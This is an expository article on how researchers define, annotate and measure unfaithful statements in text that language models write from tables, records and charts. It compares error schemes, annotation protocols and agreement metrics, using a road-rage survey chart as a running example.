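# Measuring faithfulness in text that language models write about tables and charts

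## The task and why it tests faithfulness

In data-to-text generation, a program turns structured data, such as a table, a set of records or a series of measurements, into a sentence or a few paragraphs of prose. It might write a forecast from weather readings, a match report from a box score or a product description from a list of specifications. If the data come as a chart, researchers call the task chart-to-text generation. Chart captions help anyone who reads charts, and for people with visual disabilities they are often the only way to access the data, as Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan point out in *VisText* (2023).

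A text is faithful to its source (the table, record or chart it describes) when the source supports every statement in it. Faithfulness matters because a reader who cannot see the chart cannot catch a wrong number. Language models now write much of the text about tables and charts, and although they write fluently, they still make mistakes. Tables and charts are useful for finding these mistakes because the source is small and complete, and anyone can check the text against it.

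### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest source is a record, a short list of attributes and their values. In *The E2E Dataset*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) collected about 50,000 restaurant descriptions for such records. One record gives a name (Loch Fyne), a type (restaurant), a cuisine (French), a price range (less than £20) and the fact that families are welcome. A crowd worker wrote a sentence from it describing a French, family-friendly restaurant for a budget below £20.

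Facts can also come as triples of subject, relation and object. *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023) gives the example "Alan Bean, birthPlace, Wheeler (Texas)", which becomes a sentence about where the astronaut was born. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) created a shared benchmark for turning sets of such triples into text.

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) uses larger inputs, pairing the statistics of professional basketball games with written reports. The main part of the collection is called RotoWire. Each game has 628 records, each with a type, an entity and a value, such as points, Russell Westbrook, 50. The reports average 337 words and use a fraction of the records, so a system has to choose what to mention before deciding how to word it. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removes most of that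 choice. Each of its more than 120,000 examples is a Wikipedia table with a few highlighted cells, and the task is to write one sentence about those cells. The median table has 87 cells, of which three are highlighted.

Linearisation is the step of writing a table's grid out as one string of text so that a language model can read it. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) describes how researchers flatten ToTTo's highlighted cells, their headers and the page title into a single line. Common file formats such as JSON and CSV are already strings, and current models can read them directly. Either way, the string keeps the table's values but loses its layout, so two adjacent cells may end up far apart.

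Charts add a complication because each one exists both as a picture and as the data table behind it. *Chart-to-Text* (Kantharaj, Leong and colleagues, 2022) collects 44,096 charts with human-written summaries from the statistics site Statista and the Pew Research Center. The model gets the data table in one version of the task and only the picture in the other. Charts online usually come without their tables, and only 143 of the 9,285 Pew charts had one.

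The table gives exact values but no visible shape, whereas the picture shows peaks and trends but may leave the reader to estimate values from an axis. Even values printed on the picture can be hard to match to their labels. When Kantharaj and colleagues ran text recognition over chart images and passed the result to a language model, the model often failed to connect a number with its bar. VisText, a set of 12,441 charts with captions, provides the picture, the table and a scene graph, which is a text listing of the elements drawn on the chart and their positions.

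### The road-rage chart

ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, open with a small chart that contains most of the problem. Its title is "Road rage behavior among drivers in the U.S. as of 2015", and it has five bars, listed here in paraphrase.

| Situation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had received a rude gesture | 53% |
| Had shouted or sworn at someone | 26% |
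| Had made such a gesture themselves | 17% |
| Had felt in physical danger | 13% |
| Had got out of the car to confront somebody | 4% |

The 2022 system by Kantharaj and colleagues wrote three sentences about this chart. The first correctly introduces the topic, country and year. The second says that 4% of drivers had been the target of a rude gesture. The correct figure is 53%, and 4% is the share who got out of the car to confront somebody. The third says that the survey took place online and that all participants held a valid US driving licence, but the chart contains no information on either point.

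Ul Islam and colleagues suspect that the system confused the longest bar with the shortest because of how the chart was linearised. By their account, the input string gave the title, then all the values, then all the labels. If the road-rage chart is written that way, in the order of the table above, the values run 53, 26, 17, 13, 4 and are followed by the label for receiving a rude gesture. The 4 is next to the label it was wrongly matched with, while the correct value, 53, is four numbers further back. This is consistent with their explanation, but one example cannot establish the cause. They went on to test a format that keeps each label next to its value.

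### Faithful, true, or neither

The third sentence is true. The chart's five figures match those that the travel company Expedia (2015) published from its own road-rage survey. The press release, which survives as The Auto Channel's *Expedia 2015 Road Rage Report* (2015), describes an online survey of about 1,065 adults with a valid US driver's licence. A fact-checker with internet access would pass the sentence, but it fails a check for faithfulness because the model could not have learned any of this from the chart.

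A text can also be faithful to its source but false, for example if it repeats a figure of 35% that a clerk should have entered as 53%. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) use "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the source, and they warn that some papers use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source.

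Unfaithful statements come in two kinds. A contradiction conflicts with the source, like the four percent. An unsupported statement is one that the source neither confirms nor contradicts, like the driving licences. Much of the literature calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a basketball table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. An output that gives their record as 18-4 contradicts the table. One that says Houston has won six of its last seven games may well be right, but the table has no information about recent form.

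The meaning of technical terms such as "intrinsic" has shifted, so two papers that report an "intrinsic" rate may have counted different things. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) say that an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, while an extrinsic one brings in material from outside. One of their systems summarised a news article that mentions Sadiq Khan as a candidate's main rival, and called Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because the pieces are all in the article. Under the definition of Ji and colleagues it looks more like an unsupported statement, because the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) extends faithfulness to cover disobeyed instructions and answers that are inconsistent with themselves.

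It is debatable whether a true but unsupported statement should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues considered background knowledge acceptable in a news summary if it was correct, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong. For data-to-text generation, Ji and colleagues report very little tolerance for either intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations. Counting unsupported statements as errors is also more practical, because confirming the licence claim required an eleven-year-old press release, and no annotator can do that kind of research for thousands of outputs.

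### Why the setting suits measurement

The road-rage output makes five claims to check, about the country, the year, the four percent, the online survey and the licences. The chart supports two of these claims, contradicts one and gives no evidence for the other two. Checking them takes about a minute because the chart has only a title, two axis labels and five bars.

The size of the source matters most when checking for unsupported statements. To show that a long news article doesn't imply a claim, someone has to read all of it and may still have to argue about what it implies. A reader can check a chart with five bars at a glance. Parikh and colleagues study generation from tables partly because faithfulness is often easier to assess when the source is structured. Wiseman and colleagues chose sports reports partly because such texts mainly convey what is in the database, so it is reasonable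 to judge them by their fidelity to it.

Faithfulness is also easier to judge when the text reports numbers. People can disagree about whether a summary captures the gist of an article, but they will agree that a text is wrong if it gives 4 where the table has 53.

### From rules to prompts

In early rule-based systems, a programmer wrote sentence patterns with gaps, and the program filled the gaps from the data. This approach was still in use in 2020. *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* describes an entry to that year's WebNLG challenge that turned each triple into its own sentence and copied the subject and object almost verbatim. Such a system can add little that isn't in the data, but the entry did less well on text structure and fluency.

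From the mid-2010s, researchers trained neural networks on sources paired with reference texts, which humans had written for the same sources. A forum post by Duchesneau (2015) seems to preserve something close to the reference text for the road-rage chart. The post opens in the style of a Statista caption and gives the 53 percent figure correctly.

Trained networks wrote more freely than rule-based and template systems, and departed more from the data. Dušek's lecture slides *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs* (2026) show what several systems in the 2018 E2E challenge wrote from one record, which listed only a name (Cotto), a type (coffee shop) and a location (near The Bakers). A rule-based system reported exactly these facts. TGen, a trained network, added a low price range that was not in the record, and another entry called the coffee shop a pub. On RotoWire, Wiseman and colleagues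 found in 2017 that the networks of the time wrote fluent reports but were significantly worse than templates at choosing and conveying the content.

Researchers then began starting from models already trained on large amounts of general text, as *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020) did with ToTTo, WebNLG and a set of dialogues. Today most users skip task-specific training and paste the data into a prompt with an instruction. For charts, they can supply the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024) examined models that read images, using the full Chart-to-Text test sets of 6,615 charts. Dušek describes language models as the default method for everything by mid-2026 and says their errors have become subtler.

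Prompting removed the need for human-written reference texts in training, but researchers also scored outputs by how closely they resembled these texts. This works badly when the reference text is unfaithful, as it often is. Novikova and colleagues inspected 50 pairs from E2E and found that 40% of the reference texts added something to the record or left something out. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reprints an E2E record for The Cambridge Blue, a cheap pub that serves English food. The reference text adds "delicious Tuscan Beef" for £10.50. To address this problem, ToTTo's annotators deleted whatever the table did not support. For instance, they cut the opening words about a German under-23 title from a Wikipedia sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker.

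A second weakness of published test sets is contamination. A model may have trained on the test data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Test sets can also leak through ordinary use. Dušek cites a count of more than 200 language benchmarks that reached ChatGPT through its web interface in its first year.

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, avoided both problems. They downloaded fresh data on weather, phones, ice hockey, health and general facts, and collected no reference texts. Crowd workers and a language model then compared each output with the data. This method, called reference-free evaluation, requires a source that the checker can read and understand.

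### Where the test is narrow

Doing well on this task shows that a model can stick to the information it is given, but not how it behaves when someone asks a question without supplying a source. The datasets are also tidier than the data people work with in offices. All six are entirely or mainly in English, E2E covers only restaurants, and VisText includes only charts with a single series of values.

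Faithfulness also doesn't measure omissions. A text that mentioned only the four percent who left their cars, and described them correctly, would be perfectly faithful but miss the main finding. Coverage, meaning how much of the important content a text reports, has to be measured separately.

Some statements are less clear-cut than a percentage. The road-rage chart doesn't state that "Most drivers had received a rude gesture", but the 53% implies it. ToTTo's annotators accepted anything that the table logically implied. Trends are harder to check. Tang and colleagues want captions to describe prices that fluctuate but still rise, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a given line does that. One of their crowd workers put Japan's Covid-19 cases at "approximately 160,000", and someone checking this against the picture alone has to decide how much error to allow.

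It can also be unclear what counts as the source. Obeid and Hoque (2020) collected a title with every chart for an earlier dataset, also called *Chart-to-Text*, but left the titles out of their model's input. For the road-rage chart, an input in that form would not show that the drivers were American or that the year was 2015. If a model wrote so anyway, a checker looking at the full chart would find the statement supported, even though nothing in the model's input supported it. Ul Islam and colleagues suspect that missing titles lead models to do this, filling in names from memory.

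## What counts as an error

The labels "contradiction" and "unsupported statement" are enough to describe the errors in the road-rage output. They help less when a writer rounds 53% to "about half", adds up two numbers correctly or calls a rise "sharp". Researchers who annotate errors therefore write category schemes, which list and define types of error. The schemes have different rules, so an annotator using one scheme can find a single error in a text where an annotator using another finds three.

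### Three schemes and one chart

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) sorts errors in computer-written basketball reports into six categories. The first three are incorrect numbers, incorrect names (including places and days of the week) and any other incorrect words. A context error is a phrase that misleads the reader because of the text around it. Annotators mark a statement "not checkable" if it can't be checked or would take too long to check, and they use "other" only when no other category fits.

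Their sample report has five sentences and twelve errors. Four are wrong words, such as "strong" for a first half in which the Memphis Grizzlies trailed the Phoenix Suns 46 to 52. The only context error is the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, which comes right after a sentence about the Grizzlies' scoring and so implies that he played for them. He did score 15, but for the Suns.

In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek label anything that contradicts the data "incorrect", whether the error is in a number, a name or another word. They used a single category to get clear boundaries, a simpler interface and better agreement between annotators. Their other categories are "not checkable", "misleading" and "other", and they illustrate all four with a phone. In the data, the Nokia 3310 comes in black, blue and grey and has a display of 320 by 240 pixels. In the output,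 the phone is produced in Finland (not checkable), has a 320 by 320 display (incorrect) and is available in black (misleading). The output ends with a remark that the data seem to give only partial information, which counts as "other", as do bad grammar, repetition and irrelevance.

The phone does come in black, so an annotator whose only error categories were contradiction and unsupported statement could not mark the colour as an error.

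Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, worked out seven error types for charts by reading about 50 generated captions and drawing on earlier research. They illustrate the types with a chart of turnout in US midterm elections from 1986 to 2014:

- **Value error:** a wrong figure for Asian voters in 1990.
- **Label error:** naming Asians as the group with the highest turnout.
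- **Trend error:** "increasing", when turnout fell.
- **Magnitude error:** "sharply decreasing", when the fall was not sharp.
- **Out-of-context error:** a claim about Vietnamese voters, who are not in the chart.
- **Nonsense error:** a string of meaningless symbols.
- **Grammatical error:** "are decrease". Annotators recorded these, but the researchers did not count them as factual errors.

The road-rage output contains one contradiction and two true statements that the chart doesn't support. The three schemes treat them as follows.

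| Statement in the output | Thomson and Reiter | Kasner and Dušek | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% had received a rude gesture | Incorrect number | Incorrect | Value error |
| The survey took place online | No error, because it is true | Not checkable | Out-of-context error |
| All participants had a valid US licence | No error, because it is true | Not checkable | Out-of-context error |

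Thomson and Reiter would therefore count one error, and Kasner and Dušek would count three. Huang and colleagues, who calculate their rates by sentence, would record two faulty sentences out of three because the last two claims are in the same sentence.

The schemes also use "not checkable" differently. For Kasner and Dušek, it means the data can't show whether the claim is true. Thomson and Reiter's annotators may consult websites, so for them it means they couldn't check the claim in a reasonable time. An annotator who found Expedia's press release would accept the licence claim, while one who gave up searching would mark it not checkable.

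### One mistake or several

Even when annotators agree on the categories, one can count a mistake as a single error while another counts it as two. Thomson and Reiter imagine a game in which Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, while Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds. If a report says Williams had 30 points and 6 rebounds, an annotator can mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. They instruct annotators to choose the marking with the fewest errors, which in this case means marking the name.

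This rule produces a tie on the road-rage chart. Changing 4% to 53% repairs the sentence, but so does replacing the rude gesture with getting out of the car. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the first repair suggests a value error and the second a label error. The total number of errors is the same either way, so totals are safer to compare between models than counts of a particular type.

There is no agreed way to count some errors. One report said that a player had "led the bench" when he had started the game and played badly. Some of Thomson and Reiter's annotators counted one error, and others counted two, because he was neither a leader nor on the bench. Other sentences are too garbled for their errors to be counted, such as one about a play "to give the Suns a commanding Game 1 loss". Thomson and Reiter considered adding a nonsense category but decided it was too hard to define.

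### Rounding, arithmetic and inference

Huang and colleagues' definition of a value error includes no tolerance for rounding. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for chart descriptions, allows some tolerance when matching numbers between two descriptions. How much is reasonable depends on whether the chart prints its values and on how the description is worded. For example, 53% can fairly be described as "about half" but not as "exactly half".

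Correct arithmetic is easier to defend. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, calls a text semantically consistent if the input entails everything the text conveys. Numbers entail their sum, so a correct total meets this definition. The basketball data in Thomson and Reiter give points per quarter, so a system could get a half-time score by adding the first two quarters, but the systems often made these scores up. They also almost always misused "double-double", a term for reaching double figures in exactly two of five statistics.

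A statement can be unsupported by the data even when its arithmetic is correct. On the road-rage chart, 26% of respondents had shouted or sworn at someone and 17% had made a rude gesture, but the chart doesn't support the claim that 43% had done at least one of these. The five bars add up to 113%, so some people are in more than one group, and the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 43%.

Other inferences are only probable. Thomson and Reiter discuss data that record a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but not its location. A writer who says the game was in Memphis will nearly always be right, although the league occasionally plays elsewhere. The statement is always an error if annotators judge it against the data alone, but if they judge it against the world, it is an error only when the game took place somewhere else.

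Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, tested a method that trains two models together, one to turn data into text and the other to turn text back into data. Their annotators followed a more mechanical rule, accepting an addition as a "reasonable inference" if the reference text contained it. For example, one record gives a locomotive's length as 17068.8, with no unit. Annotators accepted "millimetres" because the reference texts use it, but counted "metres", which would make the locomotive 17 kilometres long, as a hallucination.

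This rule is easy to apply, but it depends on the quality of the reference texts. When ul Islam and colleagues checked 50 reference texts for charts from Statista, they found that 20 contained information the charts did not support. If the reference text for the road-rage chart mentioned driving licences, an annotator following the rule would have to accept the licence claim. Kasner and Dušek, who had no reference texts, noticed models guessing units and avoided that problem by adding the units to the data.

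The same sentence can also get a different label if the source changes. In another example from the cycle-training study, an output states that Liselotte Grschebina was born in Israel. The record lists her nationality and place of death but not her birthplace, so Wang and colleagues count the statement as unsupported. A different record in their guidelines lists her birthplace as Karlsruhe, Germany, and the same sentence would contradict that record.

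### Words of degree

Descriptive words are harder to judge than numbers, which have a right answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a magnitude error in which an increase is called "sharp" when the chart shows a smooth one, but they don't specify how steep a sharp increase has to be. The chart's design also affects how steep a change looks. The same fall looks steeper on an axis from 40 to 50 than on one from 0 to 100, so an annotator looking at the chart may accept a word that an annotator looking at the table rejects.

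Automatic checking can also lose degree words. In *ChartFI*, a program that split descriptions into simple facts sometimes reduced "significantly increase" to "increases", which removed any error about the degree of the increase.

Annotators sometimes disagree only about what a word means. In Thomson and Reiter's study, they disagreed on whether the Bucks' "frontcourt" did most of the damage in a game, because some people use the word for two players and others for three. The researchers tried a glossary but dropped it because it complicated the task and annotators might not look up a word they thought they already knew.

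### Omissions

If a record has four facts and the task is to state all of them, leaving one out is a failure. Wang and colleagues call such omissions "information misses" and count them separately from factual errors and hallucinations, with one miss for each relation that the text leaves out. An output that places Karlsruhe in Israel names the wrong country, so it receives a factual error but no miss. Huidrom combined earlier schemes into a taxonomy whose three main types of error are omission, addition and substitution.

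A good report on a basketball game with 628 records has to leave out most of them. Neither Thomson and Reiter nor Huang and colleagues have a category for omissions. Kasner and Dušek count a few omissions, such as the missing phone colours, as misleading statements. Counting omissions as errors, instead of reporting coverage separately, could make a model that wrote only one correct sentence look as bad as a model that invented facts.

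### What readers want from a description

True background knowledge is the hardest case because many readers want it. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) gathered 582 chart descriptions and sorted their 2,147 sentences into four levels. The examples below apply the levels to the road-rage chart.

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
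| 1 | Chart type, title, axes | A bar chart shows the share of respondents in five situations. |
| 2 | Statistics, extremes, comparisons | Receiving a rude gesture was the most common, at 53%. |
| 3 | Trends and patterns that a viewer perceives | Drivers report rude gestures by others far more than their own. |
| 4 | Context, causes, specialist knowledge | The survey took place online. |

A checker with the data can verify sentences at the first two levels. Level 3 takes some judgement, for the same reasons that "sharply" does. Level 4 draws on knowledge from outside the chart. In one of Lundgard and Satyanarayan's examples, a participant attributed a fall in technology share prices to the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and mentioned the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers. About 13% of the sentences they collected were at this level. Under a strict rule, an annotator would mark such sentences as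 unsupported.

They then asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers to rank descriptions, one for each level, by usefulness. Sighted readers preferred levels 3 and 4. Blind readers preferred levels 2 and 3, and ranked level 4 among the least useful. In their comments, 19 of the 30 blind readers said descriptions should leave out context and the author's interpretation. One asked for "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates". Of the 90 sighted readers, 37 said the most useful descriptions told a story, drew a conclusion or gave deeper insight, and only four wanted context left out.

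Eyesight may not explain the whole difference. The researchers recruited blind readers through friends and Twitter and sighted readers through a crowdsourcing site, and the blind group had more formal education. Still, the blind readers, who could not compare the added context with the chart, objected to it more than the sighted readers did.

### Should outside knowledge count?

Thomson and Reiter judge reports against the world because they think this is closer to what users want. It is also more practical for annotators who know basketball. They can check facts on familiar websites without looking up what data each system received, which can differ between systems. Thomson and Reiter accept that a true statement isn't an error even if the system had no basis for it. For example, a system with no information about future games might write that the Suns will play away to the Boston Celtics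 next, and be right by "almost sheer luck".

An editor deciding whether to publish one report can reasonably ignore whether a correct claim was a lucky guess. Luck matters when measuring a model, though, because a system that guesses the next opponent correctly today will probably guess wrongly next week. With a strict rule, annotators also don't have to do searches like the one for Expedia's press release.

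ul Islam and colleagues take the strict view. They agree that background information makes a summary more interesting and that human writers have good reasons to include it, but they count it as hallucination because a reader cannot verify it from the chart. Their concern is that a model trained on such summaries does not distinguish between describing the chart and adding to it.

The disadvantage of the strict rule is that it treats a helpful, true explanation the same as an invented one. One compromise is to allow added context if the text clearly marks it, for example with "The chart does not give a reason, but". Readers who want only the facts can then skip it, and annotators can check it separately.

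*ChartFI* partly addresses this by scoring domain knowledge separately from faithfulness. Its "Acuity" score rewards relevant explanations, and part of the score depends on whether a description separates interpretation supported by evidence from speculation. The team wrote the reference texts using material from the research papers in which the charts appeared, checked every claim against both chart and paper, and removed what they could not verify. The model being tested receives only the chart, so the background knowledge in its explanations has to come from its training.

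The boundary was hard to draw even in this benchmark. The team asked researchers to describe charts from their own papers and received 49 descriptions. It excluded six as invalid, for reasons such as including context that a reader could not infer from the chart. The paper also cites Lundgard and Satyanarayan for the claim that both sighted and visually impaired readers prefer added context, but most of the blind readers in that study said the opposite.

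The strict rule is the better default for measuring faithfulness. Evaluators should count context marked as background separately, but they should still check it because it can contain false explanations.

### One output under five rules

The choice of rule matters even for a short, sensible text. This invented output describes the road-rage chart and contains several of the disputed cases:

> As of 2015, about half of US drivers had received a rude gesture, roughly three times the share who had made one. Far fewer had shouted or sworn at someone. The survey took place online. Drivers may be under-reporting their own rudeness.

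| Rule | What the annotator marks | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Statements must be true of the world | The guess about under-reporting, as not checkable | 1 |
| The chart must support statements, but marked guesses are allowed | The online survey | 1 |
| The chart must support every statement | The online survey and the guess | 2 |
| As above, and numbers must be exact | Also "about half" and "roughly three times" | 4 |
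| As above, and omissions count | Also the missing bars for feeling in danger and leaving the car | 6 |

An annotator who thinks that 26% is not "far fewer" than 53% would count one more error in every row. Equal totals can also be misleading, because judging against the world and allowing marked guesses both give one error, but in different sentences.

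## How people mark errors and how well they agree

Annotators read each output and apply the chosen rule, either by giving the whole text a single score or by marking the exact words that are wrong and saying why. Marking individual errors takes longer, but it shows developers what to fix and reveals disagreements between annotators that a single score would hide.

### Scores and labels for a whole text

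The quickest method is a rating. The annotator reads the source and the output and picks a number on a scale, and researchers average the numbers. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) lists 12 studies that used a scale from 1 to 5, seven that used 1 to 3 and six that used 0 to 100. Ratings are good enough to rank systems. But a developer can't tell from a 3 out of 5 which statement was wrong, and two annotators who both give a 3 may have objected to different statements.

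With a yes-or-no label, the annotator decides only whether the output contains an error. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) used a slightly more detailed label for hotel highlights, which are short selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Thirty people labeled each of the 120 highlights as having no error, a hallucination, a contradiction or both. The researchers also showed everyone one highlight with a glaring hallucination and removed the people who missed it, which left 19 to 22 labels per highlight. The remaining people still often disagreed, so the researchers recorded the share who saw a hallucination rather than a single answer for each highlight.

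A text with twenty errors gets the same yes-or-no label as a text with one.

### A label for each sentence

In sentence-level annotation, annotators see the source and the output and label each sentence. Huang and colleagues labelled chart captions this way and reported an agreement score (kappa, explained below) of 0.63. In a variant, annotators count facts instead. According to Thomson and Reiter, Wiseman and colleagues showed people single sentences from basketball reports and asked how many facts the game data supported and how many it contradicted.

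*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which labelled summaries of documents, found that annotators spent the most time locating the relevant passage, so it introduced a tool that pointed them to likely ones. Annotators first studied worked examples and passed a quiz on difficult cases, and a second annotator reviewed each label. They could also label a sentence "ambiguous". The sentence labels in *StorySumm* (2024), a set of 96 short stories with summaries, come with written explanations, so readers can check the reasoning behind each label.

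A sentence can still contain more than one error, like the last one in the road-rage output, but it gets only one label.

### Marked spans

In span annotation, the annotator highlights each incorrect stretch of text and labels it with an error type. Researchers can then count the spans to compare models. Dušek considers span annotation harder and more subjective than scoring, but more useful to someone who wants to act on the results.

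Few datasets contain human-marked error spans. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect hallucinated spans, was meant to combine all the available ones, and it has six. Only one, RAGTruth, is described as covering data-to-text generation. The six do not include the basketball reports discussed next. Merging the datasets also lost detail. In one dataset, annotators had sorted spans into "questionable", "benign" and "unwanted", which the benchmark reduces to hallucinated or not.

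### Thomson and Reiter's protocol

Thomson and Reiter designed their 2020 protocol as a gold standard, a careful and expensive procedure that others could use to test cheaper ones. They tried it on 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, written by three neural systems of the time.

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. At first they got workers who rushed the task or marked nothing. This stopped when they accepted only workers with Amazon's "masters" status and a US bachelor's degree. Candidates then had to re-annotate a report whose errors the researchers already knew and find at least 70% of them. Of 18 candidates, ten made no effort, four found too few errors, one passed but did no further work, and three took the job. All three were men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball.

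Each annotator marked up all 21 reports in a Word document. They highlighted every error, assigned it one of the six categories and wrote a correction, with an optional explanation. Thomson and Reiter also tried using five annotators, but this raised the cost without changing the results much.

The researchers then merged the three versions by hand. If one annotator had highlighted "Boston Celtics" and another "the Boston Celtics", the researchers treated both as the same error. They also corrected annotations that broke the guidelines. For example, some annotators had marked one error when both numbers in "30-20" were wrong, but the guidelines required two. For any remaining disagreements, the researchers used the majority annotation.

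Each annotator earned $8 per report, or about $20 an hour. With Amazon's fees, three annotators cost about $30 per report. Each report also took half an hour of a researcher's time.

The annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report. Thomson and Reiter think published sports stories would need to average fewer than one. The errors included 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words. For 21 errors, no majority of annotators chose the same category.

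Annotators agreed more often on number errors than on word errors. All three chose the same category for 124 of the 184 number errors, but for only 29 of the 80 word errors. The most common disagreement was that one annotator hadn't marked the error. This happened with 103 of the 397 errors that had a majority category, and when Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases, they concluded that the annotator had usually overlooked it. On these figures, one of these annotators working alone would have missed about 9% of the errors on average, even after passing a test that most candidates failed.

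### The accuracy shared task

A year later, Thomson and Reiter (2021) used the protocol to create the answer key for a shared task, in which several teams work on the same problem with the same data. The task, described in *Generation Challenges*, asked for quicker ways to find errors in basketball reports. The same three annotators marked the errors in 90 reports. Teams received 60 for training, and the other 30, which contained 622 errors, were the test set.

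The organisers scored each submission on recall (the share of the errors marked by the annotators that it found) and precision (the share of the errors it reported that the annotators had also marked).

| Submission | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program and one person | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 0.52 | 0.49 |
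| Laval University, program only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Eurecom | 0.08 | 0.31 |

In the best submission, a program highlighted likely errors and one person made the final decisions, which was much faster than the full protocol. The best automatic system generated true sentences from the game data and used a language model to compare each sentence of the report with the most similar generated sentences. It checked each sentence of the report separately, so it couldn't detect context errors. The other automatic systems didn't find any either.

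All the automatic systems missed the same 84 errors, which were 14% of the total. Only 27 of these were simple, such as giving a player someone else's statistics. Another 26 were faulty comparisons, such as describing the Nets as "out-scoring" the Kings 28–28. In 14 cases the report called someone the "only other" player to reach a certain total. To check this, a program has to look at the whole team and keep track of whom the report has already mentioned. Thomson and Reiter warn that the proportion of errors that all systems miss could grow as text generators stop making simple mistakes.

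The answer key itself can penalize defensible answers, because some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. One report listed "Dwyane Dragic", a player who did not exist, as the only other Raptor to reach double figures. Two annotators corrected the name to Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors. The third corrected it to Lou Williams, a real Raptor, and marked nine. The answer key used the Goran Dragic reading under the fewest-errors rule, so a submission that followed the Lou Williams reading would have lost points.

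### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items that annotators label the same way. This percentage can be misleadingly high when most items deserve the same label. If 95% of sentences are correct, two annotators who label everything "correct" without reading it will agree every time.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

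κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose three annotators label the five claims in the road-rage output. Two judge the claims against the chart, while the third has read Expedia's press release and accepts any true claim, even if the chart doesn't show it.

| Claim | "Supported" | "Error" | Pairs that agree |
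|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| The year | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| The four percent | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The online survey | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| The licences | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Observed agreement is the average of the last column, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 5 = 0.73. Expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. Here 8 of the 15 labels are "supported" and 7 are "error", so it is (8/15)² + (7/15)² = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.46. The score is low because the annotators were following different rules, not because any of them were careless.

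In 2020, Thomson and Reiter's annotators agreed on the category of an error with a kappa of 0.79. The researchers had already matched up the annotators' highlights by hand, so this figure doesn't measure how well they agreed on which words to highlight.

Without that matching, ordinary kappa doesn't work for spans. It needs a fixed list of items that every annotator labels, but in span annotation the annotators choose the items themselves, so nobody can count the items they agreed not to mark. Treating every word as an item gets around this, but then a wrong phrase of ten words counts ten times as much as a wrong number. Annotators who found the same error but highlighted different amounts of text would also appear to disagree about the extra words.

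Span F1 leaves out the unmarked text and measures how much the marked text overlaps. One annotator serves as the reference, and F1 combines the other's precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, a model writes, "Only 4 percent of drivers had received a rude gesture. The survey took place online." Anna marks seven words: "4 percent" as incorrect and "The survey took place online" as not checkable. Ben marks three words, "4 percent" and "online", all as incorrect. Measured against Anna's marks, Ben's precision is 3/3 because she also marked all three of his words. His recall is 3/7 because he marked three of her seven, and F1 is 0.6.

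This is the soft version, which ignores categories. Hard F1 counts an overlap only if the categories match, which leaves just "4 percent". Precision falls to 2/3, recall to 2/7 and F1 to 0.4. Anna and Ben noticed the same two problems, but their scores are far from 1. Some researchers count characters or whole spans instead of words, which changes the result.

The gamma score is designed for spans and gives credit for near misses. The calculation first pairs up the two annotators' spans in whichever way produces the least mismatch. A pair costs more the further apart its start and end points are, and more again if the categories differ. A span without a partner costs a fixed penalty. The average cost is called the disorder, and the calculation compares it with the disorder of randomly placed annotations:

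γ = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

If the real annotations have a disorder of 0.3 and random ones 1.2, gamma is 0.75. Identical annotations score 1, and annotations no better than random score about 0. Researchers have to choose the penalty and how much categories count relative to positions, so gamma scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same settings.

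### Agreement that hides disagreement

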